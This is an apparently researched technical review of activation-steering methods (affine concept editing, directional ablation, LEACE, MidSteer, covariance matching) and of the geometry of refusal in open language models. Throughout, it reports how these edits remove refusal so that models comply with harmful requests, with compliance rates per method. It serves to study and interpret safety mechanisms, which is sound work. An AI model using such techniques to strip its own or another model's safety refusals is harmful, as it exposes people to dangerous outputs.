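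## Tests of the affine account on refusal and other behaviours

Affine concept editing (ACE) sets the score along the refusal direction, while activation addition shifts it. ACE also measures the score from the average harmless activation rather than from the zero vector, which ablation uses. Only this choice of reference point involves an offset. Most published tests compare ACE with activation addition, so they mainly show whether setting the score works better than shifting it.

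### Ten open models

Marshall and colleagues steered refusal in ten open models, including Llama 3 70B. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard safety-testing collection, and harmless ones from Alpaca. They chose one layer near the middle of each network by looking at the steered answers, and applied ACE to every token at that layer's output. Steering at a badly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model write nonsense.

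Llama 3 70B also served as the judge. Its prompt contained five worked examples, followed by a request and an answer to classify as a refusal or not. The labels did not measure whether the answer made sense, so gibberish could count as a successful removal of refusal.

The clearest results are for Llama 3 8B, steered at layer 15. Activation addition at a given strength produced very different refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests. ACE brought the two rates much closer together, but they still differed slightly at a = 0 and a = 1. ACE controlled refusal almost completely only at a = −0.5 and a = 1.5, half a unit beyond the harmless and harmful averages.

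Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be flawed or that the edit may not remove all the information about refusal. In preliminary experiments, they tried LEACE, a more thorough method of erasing a concept, but it did not improve control and often worsened it.

The value of −0.5 complicates the argument against the zero vector. Ablation gives every activation an affine score of minus the offset, so if the offset at layer 15 were 0.5, ablation there would produce exactly the score that worked best. Marshall and colleagues don't report the offset for any model. Their Llama 3 results therefore support setting the score over shifting it, but they don't show that the harmless average is a better target than zero.

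Ablating at one layer and then adding a suitable multiple of r gives the same activation as ACE, so an experimenter can reach every activation that ACE can by searching over strengths, without computing an offset. With the offset, the experimenter knows in advance which strengths correspond to ordinary levels of refusal. In Llama 3 8B this gave a good starting point, but finding the best values still took a search.

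In the other models, ACE also came closer to full control of refusal than activation addition did, including in some where no method achieved it. Marshall and colleagues present these results almost entirely as plots, so the improvement is hard to quantify. When Siu and colleagues later compared steering methods, they left out the first generation of Qwen models, partly because the ACE experiments had shown "pathological refusal behavior" in them.

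All the published results from the ten models concern refusal. The study's published code, EleutherAI's *Steering Llama 3 (and Llama 2)* (2024), can also steer other behaviours using the datasets from the work on contrastive activation addition. Marshall and colleagues write that further study is needed to make these techniques reliable across more behaviours.

### A recurrent model that ablation broke

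The most direct evidence for an offset comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model. After ablation, it responded to a harmful request with a jumble of digits, punctuation and word fragments, but after ACE with a = 0 it responded to the same request in coherent English. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and concluded that ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2.

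A large offset would explain this. If both methods act on the same single layer, they differ only by the constant vector proj_r(m₋), so that vector must have restored the model's English.

It is unclear whether Marshall and colleagues applied ACE and ablation at the same layer. They say they always applied ACE at one layer, but don't say where they applied ablation. They describe their ablation as a replication of the method of Arditi and colleagues, who ablated at every layer. The EleutherAI code lets the user choose either one layer or all of them, so it doesn't show which they used.

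If they ablated at every layer, the model may have broken down because of the number of edits or because some layers are sensitive to editing. The second explanation is plausible because, in their search for a good layer, ACE also produced nonsense when applied at the wrong layer. The published evidence is also limited to one example output per method, with no failure rate.

### Linear and affine editing side by side

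Siu and colleagues compared linear and affine editing on larger sets of requests. Their method, COSMIC, chooses a refusal direction using the model's activations, so it doesn't need to search the model's answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry". For each candidate direction, it steers the model away from refusal on harmful requests and towards refusal on harmless ones, then measures how similar the steered activations are to the unsteered activations of the opposite group. It picks the candidate with the greatest total similarity.

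In the linear version, they ablated the direction at every layer to remove refusal and added r at one layer to induce it. In the affine version, they used ACE at one layer, with a = 0 to remove refusal and a = 1 to induce it. They tested both versions on 512 harmful and 512 harmless requests. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge compliance with the harmful requests, and searched for stock phrases to identify refusals of the harmless ones.

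The percentages in the table combine rates and differences that Siu and colleagues report separately, so some may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Harmful requests complied with: linear | Affine | Harmless requests refused: linear | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 84 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85 | 78 | 70 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91 | 81 | 79 | 95 |
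| Qwen2.5 72B | 88 | 57 | 69 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47 | 78 | 100 | 98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 53 | 2 | 76 |

ACE removed refusal more effectively in Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma models, while ablation was more effective in the other three. Siu and colleagues conclude that no single method works best everywhere. They suggest that the representation of refusal may be more linear in some models and more affine or non-linear in others.

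The first conclusion is sound, but the explanation doesn't follow from the numbers. If refusal in Qwen2.5 72B were linear, with harmless requests scoring zero on average, the offset would be zero and the two edits would be identical at any given layer. Ablation's 31-point lead must therefore have another source. One obvious candidate is that ablation acts on every layer. Another is that it may push activations past the harmless average, which also helped in Llama 3 8B.

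In all six models, COSMIC also selected different directions for the linear and affine methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the linear direction came from layer 10 and the affine one from layer 14.

The largest gap in the table, for Gemma 2 27B, probably comes from where the linear direction was extracted rather than from the choice of reference point. The direction came from the input to layer 0, at a chat-format token. The activation there is the token's embedding, which is the same for every request. The difference in means should therefore be zero or very close to it, leaving nothing to ablate or add. This would explain why linear editing had almost no effect in either test.

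The comparison is cleaner in Gemma 7B, an older model that is not in the table, because both methods used the same layer and token. Siu and colleagues also tried ACE with the selection rule used by Arditi and colleagues, and in this model the rule gave the same choice for both. They report that affine editing removed refusal more effectively than ablation, even though it acted on one layer and ablation acted on all of them. One would expect this result if the offset were large.

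The right half of the table can't reveal an offset, because activation addition doesn't depend on where zero is. Both methods should bring the average harmless request to an affine score of 1 if they use the same direction. Large differences between them, such as 70% against 30% in Llama 3.1 70B, more likely come from the choice of direction and layer.

#### Side effects and bad reference points

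Siu and colleagues found no sign that ablation does more general damage than ACE. It should do more if the zero vector lay far outside a model's normal range. On a set of school science questions, neither COSMIC version changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points in any of the six models. On TruthfulQA, the method that removed more refusal also reduced accuracy more in five of the six. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, accuracy fell 9.9 points with ACE and 3.2 with ablation. The losses seem to depend more on how well the steering worked than on the reference point. However, these are multiple-choice tests and could miss damage to longer answers.

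Another of their experiments shows what can happen when the reference point is wrong. They computed the means and chose the direction using requests that included an instruction to refuse everything, then tested the resulting edits without that instruction. The "harmless" average came from requests that the model was refusing, so it no longer represented the absence of refusal.

ACE became less effective at removing refusal in all six models. In Gemma 2 9B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 78% to 11% under ACE and from 47% to 38% under ablation, which uses no reference point. In Llama 3.1 8B, compliance fell from 84% to 43% under ACE but rose from 62% to 84% under ablation. A bad reference point may partly explain ACE's decline, but the directions changed too. In Qwen2.5 72B, compliance under ablation fell from 88% to 17%, a larger drop than under ACE.

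Siu and colleagues also tried to restore refusal in five models that had lost most of it, using ACE with values of 1, 2 and 3. A value of 1 lowered compliance with harmful requests by 10 to 20 percentage points and had little effect on harmless ones. Larger values did not reliably lower compliance further, and in Gemma 2 9B they made the model comply more often than it had before steering. Siu and colleagues take this as evidence against both the linear and the affine account, because under either one refusal should increase with the value.

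Failures to predict behaviour at scores of 2 and 3 are weaker evidence against the affine account than they seem. These scores lie one and two units beyond the average harmful request, where the model may have few ordinary activations. An affine score can measure refusal well between the averages for harmless and harmful requests and still fail to predict behaviour far outside that range.

### Setting a trait or pushing it

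Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) proposed a method they call parameterised steering in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. They describe activation addition as pushing an activation by a fixed amount, whereas their method sets it to the desired strength of a trait. This is the same operation as ACE, though they don't cite Marshall and colleagues.

Their scale runs from k = −1, the mean without the trait, to k = 1, the mean with it. For any k, the target is a weighted average of the two means:

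t(k) = ((1 + k)/2) m₊ + ((1 − k)/2) m₋

The method then moves the activation along r until its component matches the target's:

v' = v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(t(k))

Since m₊ = m₋ + r, the target equals m₋ + ((1 + k)/2) r. Substituting this gives

v' = v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(m₋) + ((1 + k)/2) r

This is the ACE formula with a = (1 + k)/2. The values k = −1, 0 and 1 correspond to a = 0, 0.5 and 1, so the two methods differ only in scale.

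Ogasawara and colleagues adjust the scale further by searching the training data for the range of strengths over which a trait responds steadily, then setting −1 and 1 at the ends of that range. For power-seeking, activation addition worked best between about −0.6 and 0.5 copies of r. Outside that range, its effect levelled off at one end and reversed at the other. As with refusal in Llama 3 8B, the most useful settings had to be found by experiment rather than taken from the two means.

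#### One trait at a time

Ogasawara and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, using questions with two possible answers. The questions tested traits such as power-seeking, wealth-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, but not refusal. They measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that matched the trait, averaged over all the questions.

Setting and pushing performed about equally well at steering a single trait, and pushing covered a wider range for a few traits. This is evidence against a large practical gain from using ACE as a general-purpose steering method.

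This result doesn't contradict the advantage that Marshall and colleagues found for refusal, because they tested requests that started at very different levels along the refusal direction. Setting the level to a fixed value removes those differences, which adding a fixed amount would preserve. Questions about a single trait probably start closer together, which leaves less variation to remove. An average over questions would also hide most of the improvement, since it doesn't measure how much individual answers differ.

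#### Two traits at once

The results are less consistent when two traits change together. Directions for related traits can be nearly parallel, so pushing along one also pushes along the other. The directions for power-seeking and coordination, for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Setting the traits one after the other has a different problem, because setting the second partly undoes the first. Ogasawara and colleagues fix this by orthogonalisation, a change of coordinates that gives each trait its own coordinate, so the order of setting them no longer matters.

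The table shows how far one trait could be moved while a second, related trait was held at a low or high setting. Each figure is an average over pairs of traits. The first two rows use the model's preference between two answers. For the last row, GPT-5-mini rated written answers from 0 to 10, so that row's figures are on a different scale.

| Test | Second trait | Pushing | Setting | Setting with orthogonalisation |
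|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, preferences | Low / high | 1.55 / 1.79 | 3.22 / 3.04 | 3.22 / 3.51 |
| Qwen 3 8B, preferences | Low / high | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.47 / 0.30 | 0.69 / 0.38 |
| Written answers | Low / high | 1.95 / 2.79 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 2.24 / 3.29 |

On Llama 2, setting gave nearly twice the range of pushing. Qwen 3 8B was tested only with two traits at once, and there plain setting did somewhat worse than pushing. On written answers, plain setting hardly changed the trait. Orthogonalisation fixed most of this, but setting with orthogonalisation still did worse than pushing on Qwen 3 8B when the second trait was high.

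The best results for setting come from three benchmarks of social bias, toxic language and false beliefs, run on Llama 3.1 8B. Without steering, the model preferred the desired answer on 59.5%, 89.0% and 63.0% of questions. Setting raised these figures to 72.0%, 96.0% and 84.0%. Pushing lowered them to 59.0%, 81.0% and 54.0%, so part of setting's large advantage over pushing comes from the harm pushing did.

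None of these experiments includes ablation or any other method that sets the score relative to the zero vector. Like the Llama 3 results, they test whether setting the score works better than pushing it, but they do not test the offset.

### Changing only the reference point

The evidence that the offset matters for refusal comes mainly from RWKV v5 and Gemma 7B, and the number of edited layers may confound both results. Ablation's success in other models is compatible with both the linear and the affine accounts.

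To isolate the offset, an experimenter would keep the direction, layer, tokens and requests fixed and change only the target c in

v' = v + (c − s(v)) r

Setting c = 0 gives ablation, and setting c = s(m₋) gives ACE with a = 0. Dang and Ngo made this kind of comparison at the last layer and found that measuring from the zero vector explains much of why ablation fails in some models.

Researchers should repeat the comparison of c = 0 and c = s(m₋) in the middle layers, where they usually steer refusal, and include values of c between these two and on either side of them. They should test models with both small and large offsets. If the affine account is right, c = s(m₋) should remove refusal and keep the text coherent in all of these models, whereas c = 0 should do so reliably only in those with small offsets. If the best value consistently lies beyond the harmless average, as it did in Llama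 3 8B, refusal may still be an affine function of the activations, but its zero would not be at the harmless average.

Experiments that edit several layers need a separate reference point for each one, because the average harmless activation changes from layer to layer.

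## Affine maps that erase or replace a concept with the least change

Directional ablation, activation addition and ACE all have the form

v' = Av + b

where A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. Activation addition leaves Av equal to v and puts a r in b. Directional ablation uses the matrix that removes the component along r and sets b to zero, so it is linear in the strict sense. ACE uses the same matrix as ablation but usually has a non-zero b. Writing the methods this way turns the choice between them into an optimisation problem. One fixes what the edit must achieve, then finds the A and b that change the activations least. The solution includes a reference point, so nobody has to choose one by hand.

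### What counts as erasing a concept

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses a condition called linear guardedness. A set of activations linearly guards a concept if no linear probe, even one with a constant term, predicts the concept with a lower average loss than the best fixed guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including the usual losses for training probes.

They proved that this holds exactly when the activations with the concept and those without it have the same mean. Equal means are sufficient because a linear probe's average output on a group equals its output on the group's mean. Under a convex loss, variation around that average cannot reduce the loss, so the probe does no better than it would if every activation were replaced by its group's mean. If the two means are equal, this replacement makes every input identical, so the probe can do no better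 than a constant prediction.

Equal means are in turn equivalent to zero covariance between the activation and the concept's label. If the label z is 1 with the concept and 0 without it, and p is the share of examples with the concept, then

Cov(v, z) = p(1 − p) r

where r is the difference in means. The covariance is just a rescaled r, and it is zero exactly when r is.

An edit v' = Av + b changes the difference in means from r to Ar, because b cancels in the subtraction. The edit therefore erases the concept, in this linear sense, exactly when Ar = 0. Ablation and ACE both meet this condition. Replacing every activation with the zero vector also meets it, but erases all other information too. Activation addition does not meet it, because shifting all the activations by the same vector leaves the difference in means unchanged.

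The constant b, and therefore the disputed choice of reference point, affects only how far the edit moves the activations, not whether a linear probe can still find the concept.

### The smallest edit that works

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the solution to this problem: among all A and b with Ar = 0, minimise the average of ‖Av + b − v‖². Let μ be the mean of all the activations, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. For a yes-or-no concept and an invertible Σ, the solution simplifies to

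v' = v − t(v) r

t(v) = r · Σ⁻¹(v − μ) / (r · Σ⁻¹r)

Ablation has the same form with t(v) = r · v / ‖r‖². Both methods move activations along r, but LEACE calculates how far to move them using Σ⁻¹ and their offset from the overall mean.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ comes from whitening. Activations usually vary more in some directions than in others, and one coordinate partly predicts another. Whitening transforms them so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. LEACE whitens the activations, removes the concept's direction with a perpendicular projection, and reverses the whitening. In the original coordinates, this projection is slanted. It keeps the part of an activation's position along r that the other coordinates can predict without the concept.

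A small example, adapted from one by Belrose and colleagues, shows the two differences separately. Suppose the activations with the concept are (1, 5) and (−1, 3), and those without it are (1, 3) and (−1, 1). The group means are (0, 4) and (0, 2), so r = (0, 2) and μ = (0, 3). The first coordinate carries no information about the concept, but it helps predict the second.

| Edit | Activations starting with 1 | Activations starting with −1 | Average squared change |
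|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 11 |
| ACE, a = 0 | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 3 |
| ACE, a = 0.5 | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, 4) | (−1, 2) | 1 |

All four edits erase the concept completely, since activations with and without it end up in the same places. Ablation has a mean squared change of 11 because it moves the mean of the second coordinate from 3 to 0, and moving the mean by a distance c adds c² to the mean squared change. Keeping the mean at 3 reduces the total to 2. Whitening reduces it to 1, because LEACE preserves the part of the second coordinate that the first one predicts.

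Belrose and colleagues also proved that the same map is optimal whichever inner product is used to measure the size of the change, so the dispute over the right inner product for activations doesn't affect the choice of map. The formula also gives equivalent results after any invertible change of coordinates, whether a shift, a rotation or a stretch. ACE gives equivalent results after shifts but not after stretches, because its projection uses the ordinary dot product.

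### When ablation is already optimal

In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that directional ablation is identical to LEACE when the activations have zero mean and are already white, meaning that their covariance is the identity.

These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. Comparing the two formulas for t(v) shows what ablation really needs:

- The overall mean must have no component along r. This condition concerns the reference point.
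- An activation's position along r must be uncorrelated with its position in every perpendicular direction. This condition concerns the slant of the projection.

A model can meet either condition without the other. If it fails only the first, adding a constant to ablation fixes the problem, but no constant helps if it fails only the second.

The first condition also differs from that in the affine account of refusal. LEACE keeps the overall mean, μ = m₋ + p r, whereas ACE with a = 0 moves activations to the level of m₋, the mean without the behaviour. If half the requests are harmful, LEACE leaves the average activation halfway between the harmless and harmful levels. This suits erasure, which aims to make the two groups indistinguishable, but someone trying to stop a model from refusing wants harmful requests to look harmless.

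An edit can achieve one of these aims without the other. Dang and Ngo's measurements at the last layer of Llama 3.2 3B put the zero vector roughly midway between harmless and harmful requests. Ablation there comes close to meeting the first condition for optimal erasure but leaves harmful requests well short of the harmless level. Marshall and colleagues reported that LEACE failed to improve control of refusal. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the size of the edit and does not cover how the model behaves afterwards.

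#### Does the smaller edit do less damage?

Belrose and colleagues tested this by erasing part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from the input to every layer of seven language models. They compared LEACE with an orthogonal projection that has no constant term, which is in effect directional ablation for a concept with many categories. The table shows how badly four of the models predict text, in bits per byte, and the last column gives the score for guessing from token frequencies alone.

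| Model | No erasure | LEACE | Orthogonal projection | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Both methods remove all the linearly readable information about the concept from the data used to fit them, so the extra loss under the orthogonal projection probably comes from damage to other information. That loss made every model worse than guessing from frequencies. Erasing random directions did almost no harm. The orthogonal projection lacks both the constant and the whitening, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them helped.

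The slanted projection that whitening produces can lengthen activations, and in early runs LEACE made them grow without limit at certain layers of some models. Belrose and colleagues solved this by blending in some of the orthogonal projection wherever LEACE would have increased the total variance. Whitening also needs far more data than ACE, which requires only two means. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has over eight million distinct entries. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated theirs from 50,000 samples, though about 5,000 seemed to be enough in Llama 2 7B. The 256 requests that Arditi and colleagues used to find a refusal direction would be far too few to estimate such a matrix.

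### Replacing one concept with another

The LEACE edit subtracts t(v) r once, which removes the linear difference between the groups. Subtracting it twice reverses the difference and so switches the concepts. Gaintseva and colleagues call the doubled edit LEACE-Switch. The same edit turns horses into motorcycles and motorcycles into horses.

MidSteer is their one-way alternative. Let c₁ be the covariance between the activations and the label of the concept to replace, and c₂ the covariance with the label of its replacement. Each points from the overall mean towards the mean of the activations with that concept. MidSteer finds the smallest affine edit after which the activations have the covariance c₂ with the first label. For a single pair of concepts, the general formula reduces to

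v' = v + t₁(v) (c₂ − c₁)

t₁(v) = c₁ · Σ⁻¹(v − μ) / (c₁ · Σ⁻¹c₁)

The number t₁(v) measures how much of the first concept the activation v contains, relative to the average. The map doesn't change an activation that contains an average amount of the concept. Setting c₂ = 0 gives LEACE, and setting c₂ = −c₁ gives LEACE-Switch.

The one-way edit worked well on Llama 2 7B. When Gaintseva and colleagues multiplied each edit by 3, answers to prompts about horses scored 9.5 out of 10 for relevance to motorcycles under MidSteer and 7.5 under LEACE-Switch. On prompts already about motorcycles, MidSteer kept the score at 9.8, whereas LEACE-Switch cut it from 9.7 to 3.4. However, MidSteer had almost no effect at strength 1, which the theory treats as a full replacement, so matching a covariance exactly doesn't guarantee that the model's output will change accordingly.

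#### From toxicity to helpfulness

In their safety test, they tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat by editing the output of every attention component while the model continued prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. One classifier scored toxicity, and another model scored helpfulness. A third scored, from 0 to 10, how relevant answers on four unrelated concepts (sarcasm, politeness, creativity and mathematics) stayed. The table shows the results at strength 5, the highest they tested.

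| Method | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | .371 | .117 | 8.46 |
| Plain steering | .380 | .029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | .346 | .116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | .281 | .117 | 8.48 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity most and left the unrelated concepts intact, though it did not make the model more helpful. The toxicity scores didn't fall steadily with strength. MidSteer scored .388 at strength 1, which is worse than no steering, then .309 at 3 and .330 at 4. In Qwen2.5 14B, MidSteer had no advantage on toxicity. The scores at strength 5 were .239 for plain steering, .244 for LEACE-Switch and .256 for MidSteer, compared with .265 for the unedited model. Plain steering again damaged helpfulness and unrelated concepts at that strength.

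"Plain steering" here is a multiple of ablation, not activation addition:

v' = v − β proj_r(v)

With β = 5, plain steering multiplies the whole component along r by −4. If text unrelated to toxicity has a component of 1 along r, the edit changes that component to −4. LEACE-Switch would leave the same text unchanged if its activation equalled the overall mean. Using zero instead of the mean as the reference point could therefore explain why plain steering lost so much on unrelated concepts.

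The comparison can't establish this, because LEACE-Switch adds both the reference point and the whitening to plain steering. Testing plain steering measured from the mean, but without whitening, would separate their effects. MidSteer and LEACE-Switch share both features, so the gap between them reflects their different editing goals.

### Matching the spread as well as the mean

Erasure is the wrong goal for toxicity, according to Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*. A model that can't distinguish toxic text from non-toxic text might even produce more of it. They therefore looked for the smallest affine edit that moves only the activations with a concept and gives them the same mean as those without it. The answer is a plain shift:

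v' = v + m₋ − m₊

This is activation addition, with the difference in means subtracted once and only from activations that have the concept. The result gives a theoretical justification for using the difference in means as a steering vector. The method requires identifying which activations have the concept. For toxicity, Singh and colleagues applied the edit whenever an activation was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. With that rule, the whole procedure is no longer a single affine map.

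Their second method also matches the covariances:

v' = m₋ + T(v − m₊)

The matrix T converts the spread and correlations of the first group into those of the second. In one dimension, T is the second group's standard deviation divided by the first's. Suppose harmful requests have a mean affine score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and harmless ones have a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A harmful request that scores 1.4 moves to 0.4 under the plain shift, and to 0.2 under the map that also matches the spreads. ACE with a = 0 would move every request to 0.

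The formula assumes that both covariance matrices are invertible. If both groups are also normally distributed, it gives the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least change. If the groups are not normally distributed, the formula still matches their means and covariances, but the distributions may differ in other ways.

Covariance matching reduced toxicity or bias more than the shift did in two of the three experiments. In GPT-2 large, the measured probability of toxic output fell from 0.25 to 0.16 with the shift and to 0.09 with covariance matching, while perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7, respectively. Another experiment used classifiers trained to predict people's professions from Llama 2 7B's activations on their biographies. The gap in success rate between men and women was 0.143 originally, 0.133 after LEACE, 0.139 after the shift and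 0.085 after covariance matching. In a test on bias between dialects, the shift and covariance matching did about equally well.

#### One coordinate at a time

Activation transport, from Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoids estimating a full covariance matrix by treating every coordinate separately. For each one, it sorts the values from the two groups, pairs them in order and fits a straight line:

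x' = ωx + β

The slope ω adjusts the spread, and the constant β makes the means match. If the two groups have equal spread and similarly shaped distributions, ω is about 1 and the edit is a plain shift. A strength λ between 0 and 1 moves each value that fraction of the way to its target.

This approach assumes the coordinates are independent, so it ignores the correlations that LEACE uses. It also assumes that a straight line maps the values well enough, and typically estimates that line from a few hundred examples. When removing a concept, Rodríguez and colleagues edit only values inside the range they observed, because the line is least reliable outside it. Rotating the axes would change the result, which is awkward in the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special meaning. Rodríguez and colleagues mostly applied the method to the outputs of attention and normalisation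 layers instead.

Adjusting the spread made little difference to their main results. The table compares the full method with a version that only shifts the mean.

| Test | Model | No steering | Mean shift | Full line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations (%) | Gemma 2 2B | 4.17 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Toxic continuations (%) | Llama 3 8B | 5.80 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Gemma 2 2B | 21.05 | 25.07 | 26.00 |
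| TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Llama 3 8B | 25.46 | 32.88 | 33.22 |

The slope more clearly affected which strength setting, λ, worked best. In tests that made Gemma 2 2B write about a chosen concept, the full method worked best at about λ = 1, as the theory predicts, whereas the mean shift worked best at about λ = 2.5.

These results seem to conflict with the large gain that Singh and colleagues found from matching covariances. One possible reason is that correlations between coordinates matter more than the spread of each one. But the two studies also used different models, edited different layers and applied the edits to different sets of activations, so comparing them doesn't settle the question.

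### What linear erasure leaves behind

Linear guardedness gives no guarantee against non-linear probes. Suppose that activations containing a concept have a value of −1 or 1 along some direction, in equal numbers, and that activations without it have a value of 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, so linear probes fail, but squaring the value reveals the concept every time. A language model's feed-forward components are non-linear and could in principle detect a concept in a similar way after an edit.

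Matching covariances removes this clue by giving the two groups the same spread. In the experiment with biographies, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label after covariance matching, as expected by chance. More complicated clues could remain. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

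Even against linear probes, the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) shows that the remaining difference in means on new data tends to grow with the number of dimensions and shrink with the number of examples.

They also prove that linear information can survive within subgroups. Suppose most harmful requests in a dataset are about chemistry and most harmless ones are not. After LEACE erases harmfulness, harmful and harmless requests have the same mean activation overall. But if the mean activation still differs between chemistry and other topics, harmful and harmless requests must have different means within at least one of the two topic groups. A linear probe applied only to that group can distinguish them. He and colleagues found this kind of leakage in image models. After they erased the presence of a chest tube from X-ray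 representations, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

An earlier result from Belrose and colleagues fits the same pattern. They erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured the gap between a profession classifier's success rates for men and women within each profession. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations.

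## How many directions refusal uses, and whether they curve

Adding an offset can't fix the single-direction account if refusal uses several directions or follows a curve. Several studies have found more than one refusal direction. The evidence for curvature is much weaker, and some of it relies on pictures that would look similar without any curvature.

### Cones of refusal directions

The difference in means gives one vector per layer and token, so it can't reveal two refusal directions at the same layer and token. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues instead searched for directions by gradient descent, starting from a random vector and adjusting it in many small steps to meet three conditions. Adding the vector should cause refusals, ablating it should stop them, and ablating it should leave the answers to harmless requests unchanged.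 Arditi and colleagues had used much the same conditions to choose among their candidates.

They tried this on seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In Llama 3 8B, ablating either the new direction or the difference in means raised a score for harmful compliance from about 3 to about 80 out of 100. TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 1.8 points with the new direction and 4.1 with the difference in means. So at least one other direction works about as well as the difference in means and has fewer side effects.

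They then looked for whole cones of such directions. An N-dimensional cone consists of every vector

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the vectors bᵢ are perpendicular and have length one, and the multipliers λᵢ are zero or positive, with at least one above zero. In two dimensions this is a quarter of a plane. In three, it is the space that opens out from the corner of a room. The multipliers can't be negative because moving backwards along a refusal direction should weaken refusal. The cone describes directions to add or remove, and the activations themselves need not lie inside it.

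The search adjusted the vectors bᵢ until they, and directions sampled between them, met the three conditions as well as possible. Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured how much the model complied with harmful requests after each one was ablated. The weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in the smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the decline was sharp at five dimensions. The directions were more reliable for causing refusal than for removing it by ablation, and in the Qwen2.5 models nearly all directions from the larger cones still caused refusal.

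A model with only one refusal mechanism could produce the same pattern. Suppose later layers compute a single score, w · v, and the model refuses when it is high. Adding a vector u raises the score whenever w · u is positive, which is true of half of all directions. Ablation needs closer alignment with w. If an N-dimensional cone is centred on w, each bᵢ has a cosine of 1/√N with w. Ablating one of them from an activation that lies along w removes only 1/N of the score, which is a half in two dimensions and a fifth in five. Larger cones would therefore still work for adding refusal but become weaker at removing it. This sketch ignores that the experiments ablated at every layer, but it shows that finding a cone is not enough to establish that there are several mechanisms.

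### A stricter test than orthogonality

Ablating one direction can change the score along a perpendicular direction in later layers, because those layers compute non-linear functions of the whole activation. The score at the ablated layer itself stays the same. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and ablated each separately on 128 harmful requests. In both cases, later activations became less aligned with the other direction.

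They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer considered. When they added this requirement to the search, they found several directions independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each suppressed refusal more than a random vector did, though those found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such improvement.

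These results are better evidence that refusal has several inputs than the cones are, because the effect of one direction does not seem to pass through the other. The inputs could still meet in a single decision later in the network. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which they produced using the difference in means. The search may therefore have found several routes to one effect. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post on refusal components, similarly says there is not yet proof that geometrically distinct components have distinct causes.

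The criterion also depends on the choice of origin, because it uses cosines. If we ablate the second coordinate of the activation (3, 4), the first coordinate stays at 3, but the cosine between the activation and the first axis rises from 0.6 to 1 because the activation is now shorter. Two perpendicular directions can therefore fail the test just because one of them accounts for much of the activation's length, as it would if its offset were large. Measuring cosines from the mean harmless activation could change which directions count as independent.

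### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are unclear or that they cannot fulfil. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a difference in means for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as human, and two cover incomplete or unanswerable requests. The last kind comes from a test of over-refusal.

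In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for crime and hate speech were nearly parallel (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were nearly perpendicular (−0.06). Directions recomputed from new prompts of the same kind had average cosines of at least 0.95, so sampling error doesn't explain the differences. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and policy, the other for unclear or impossible requests.

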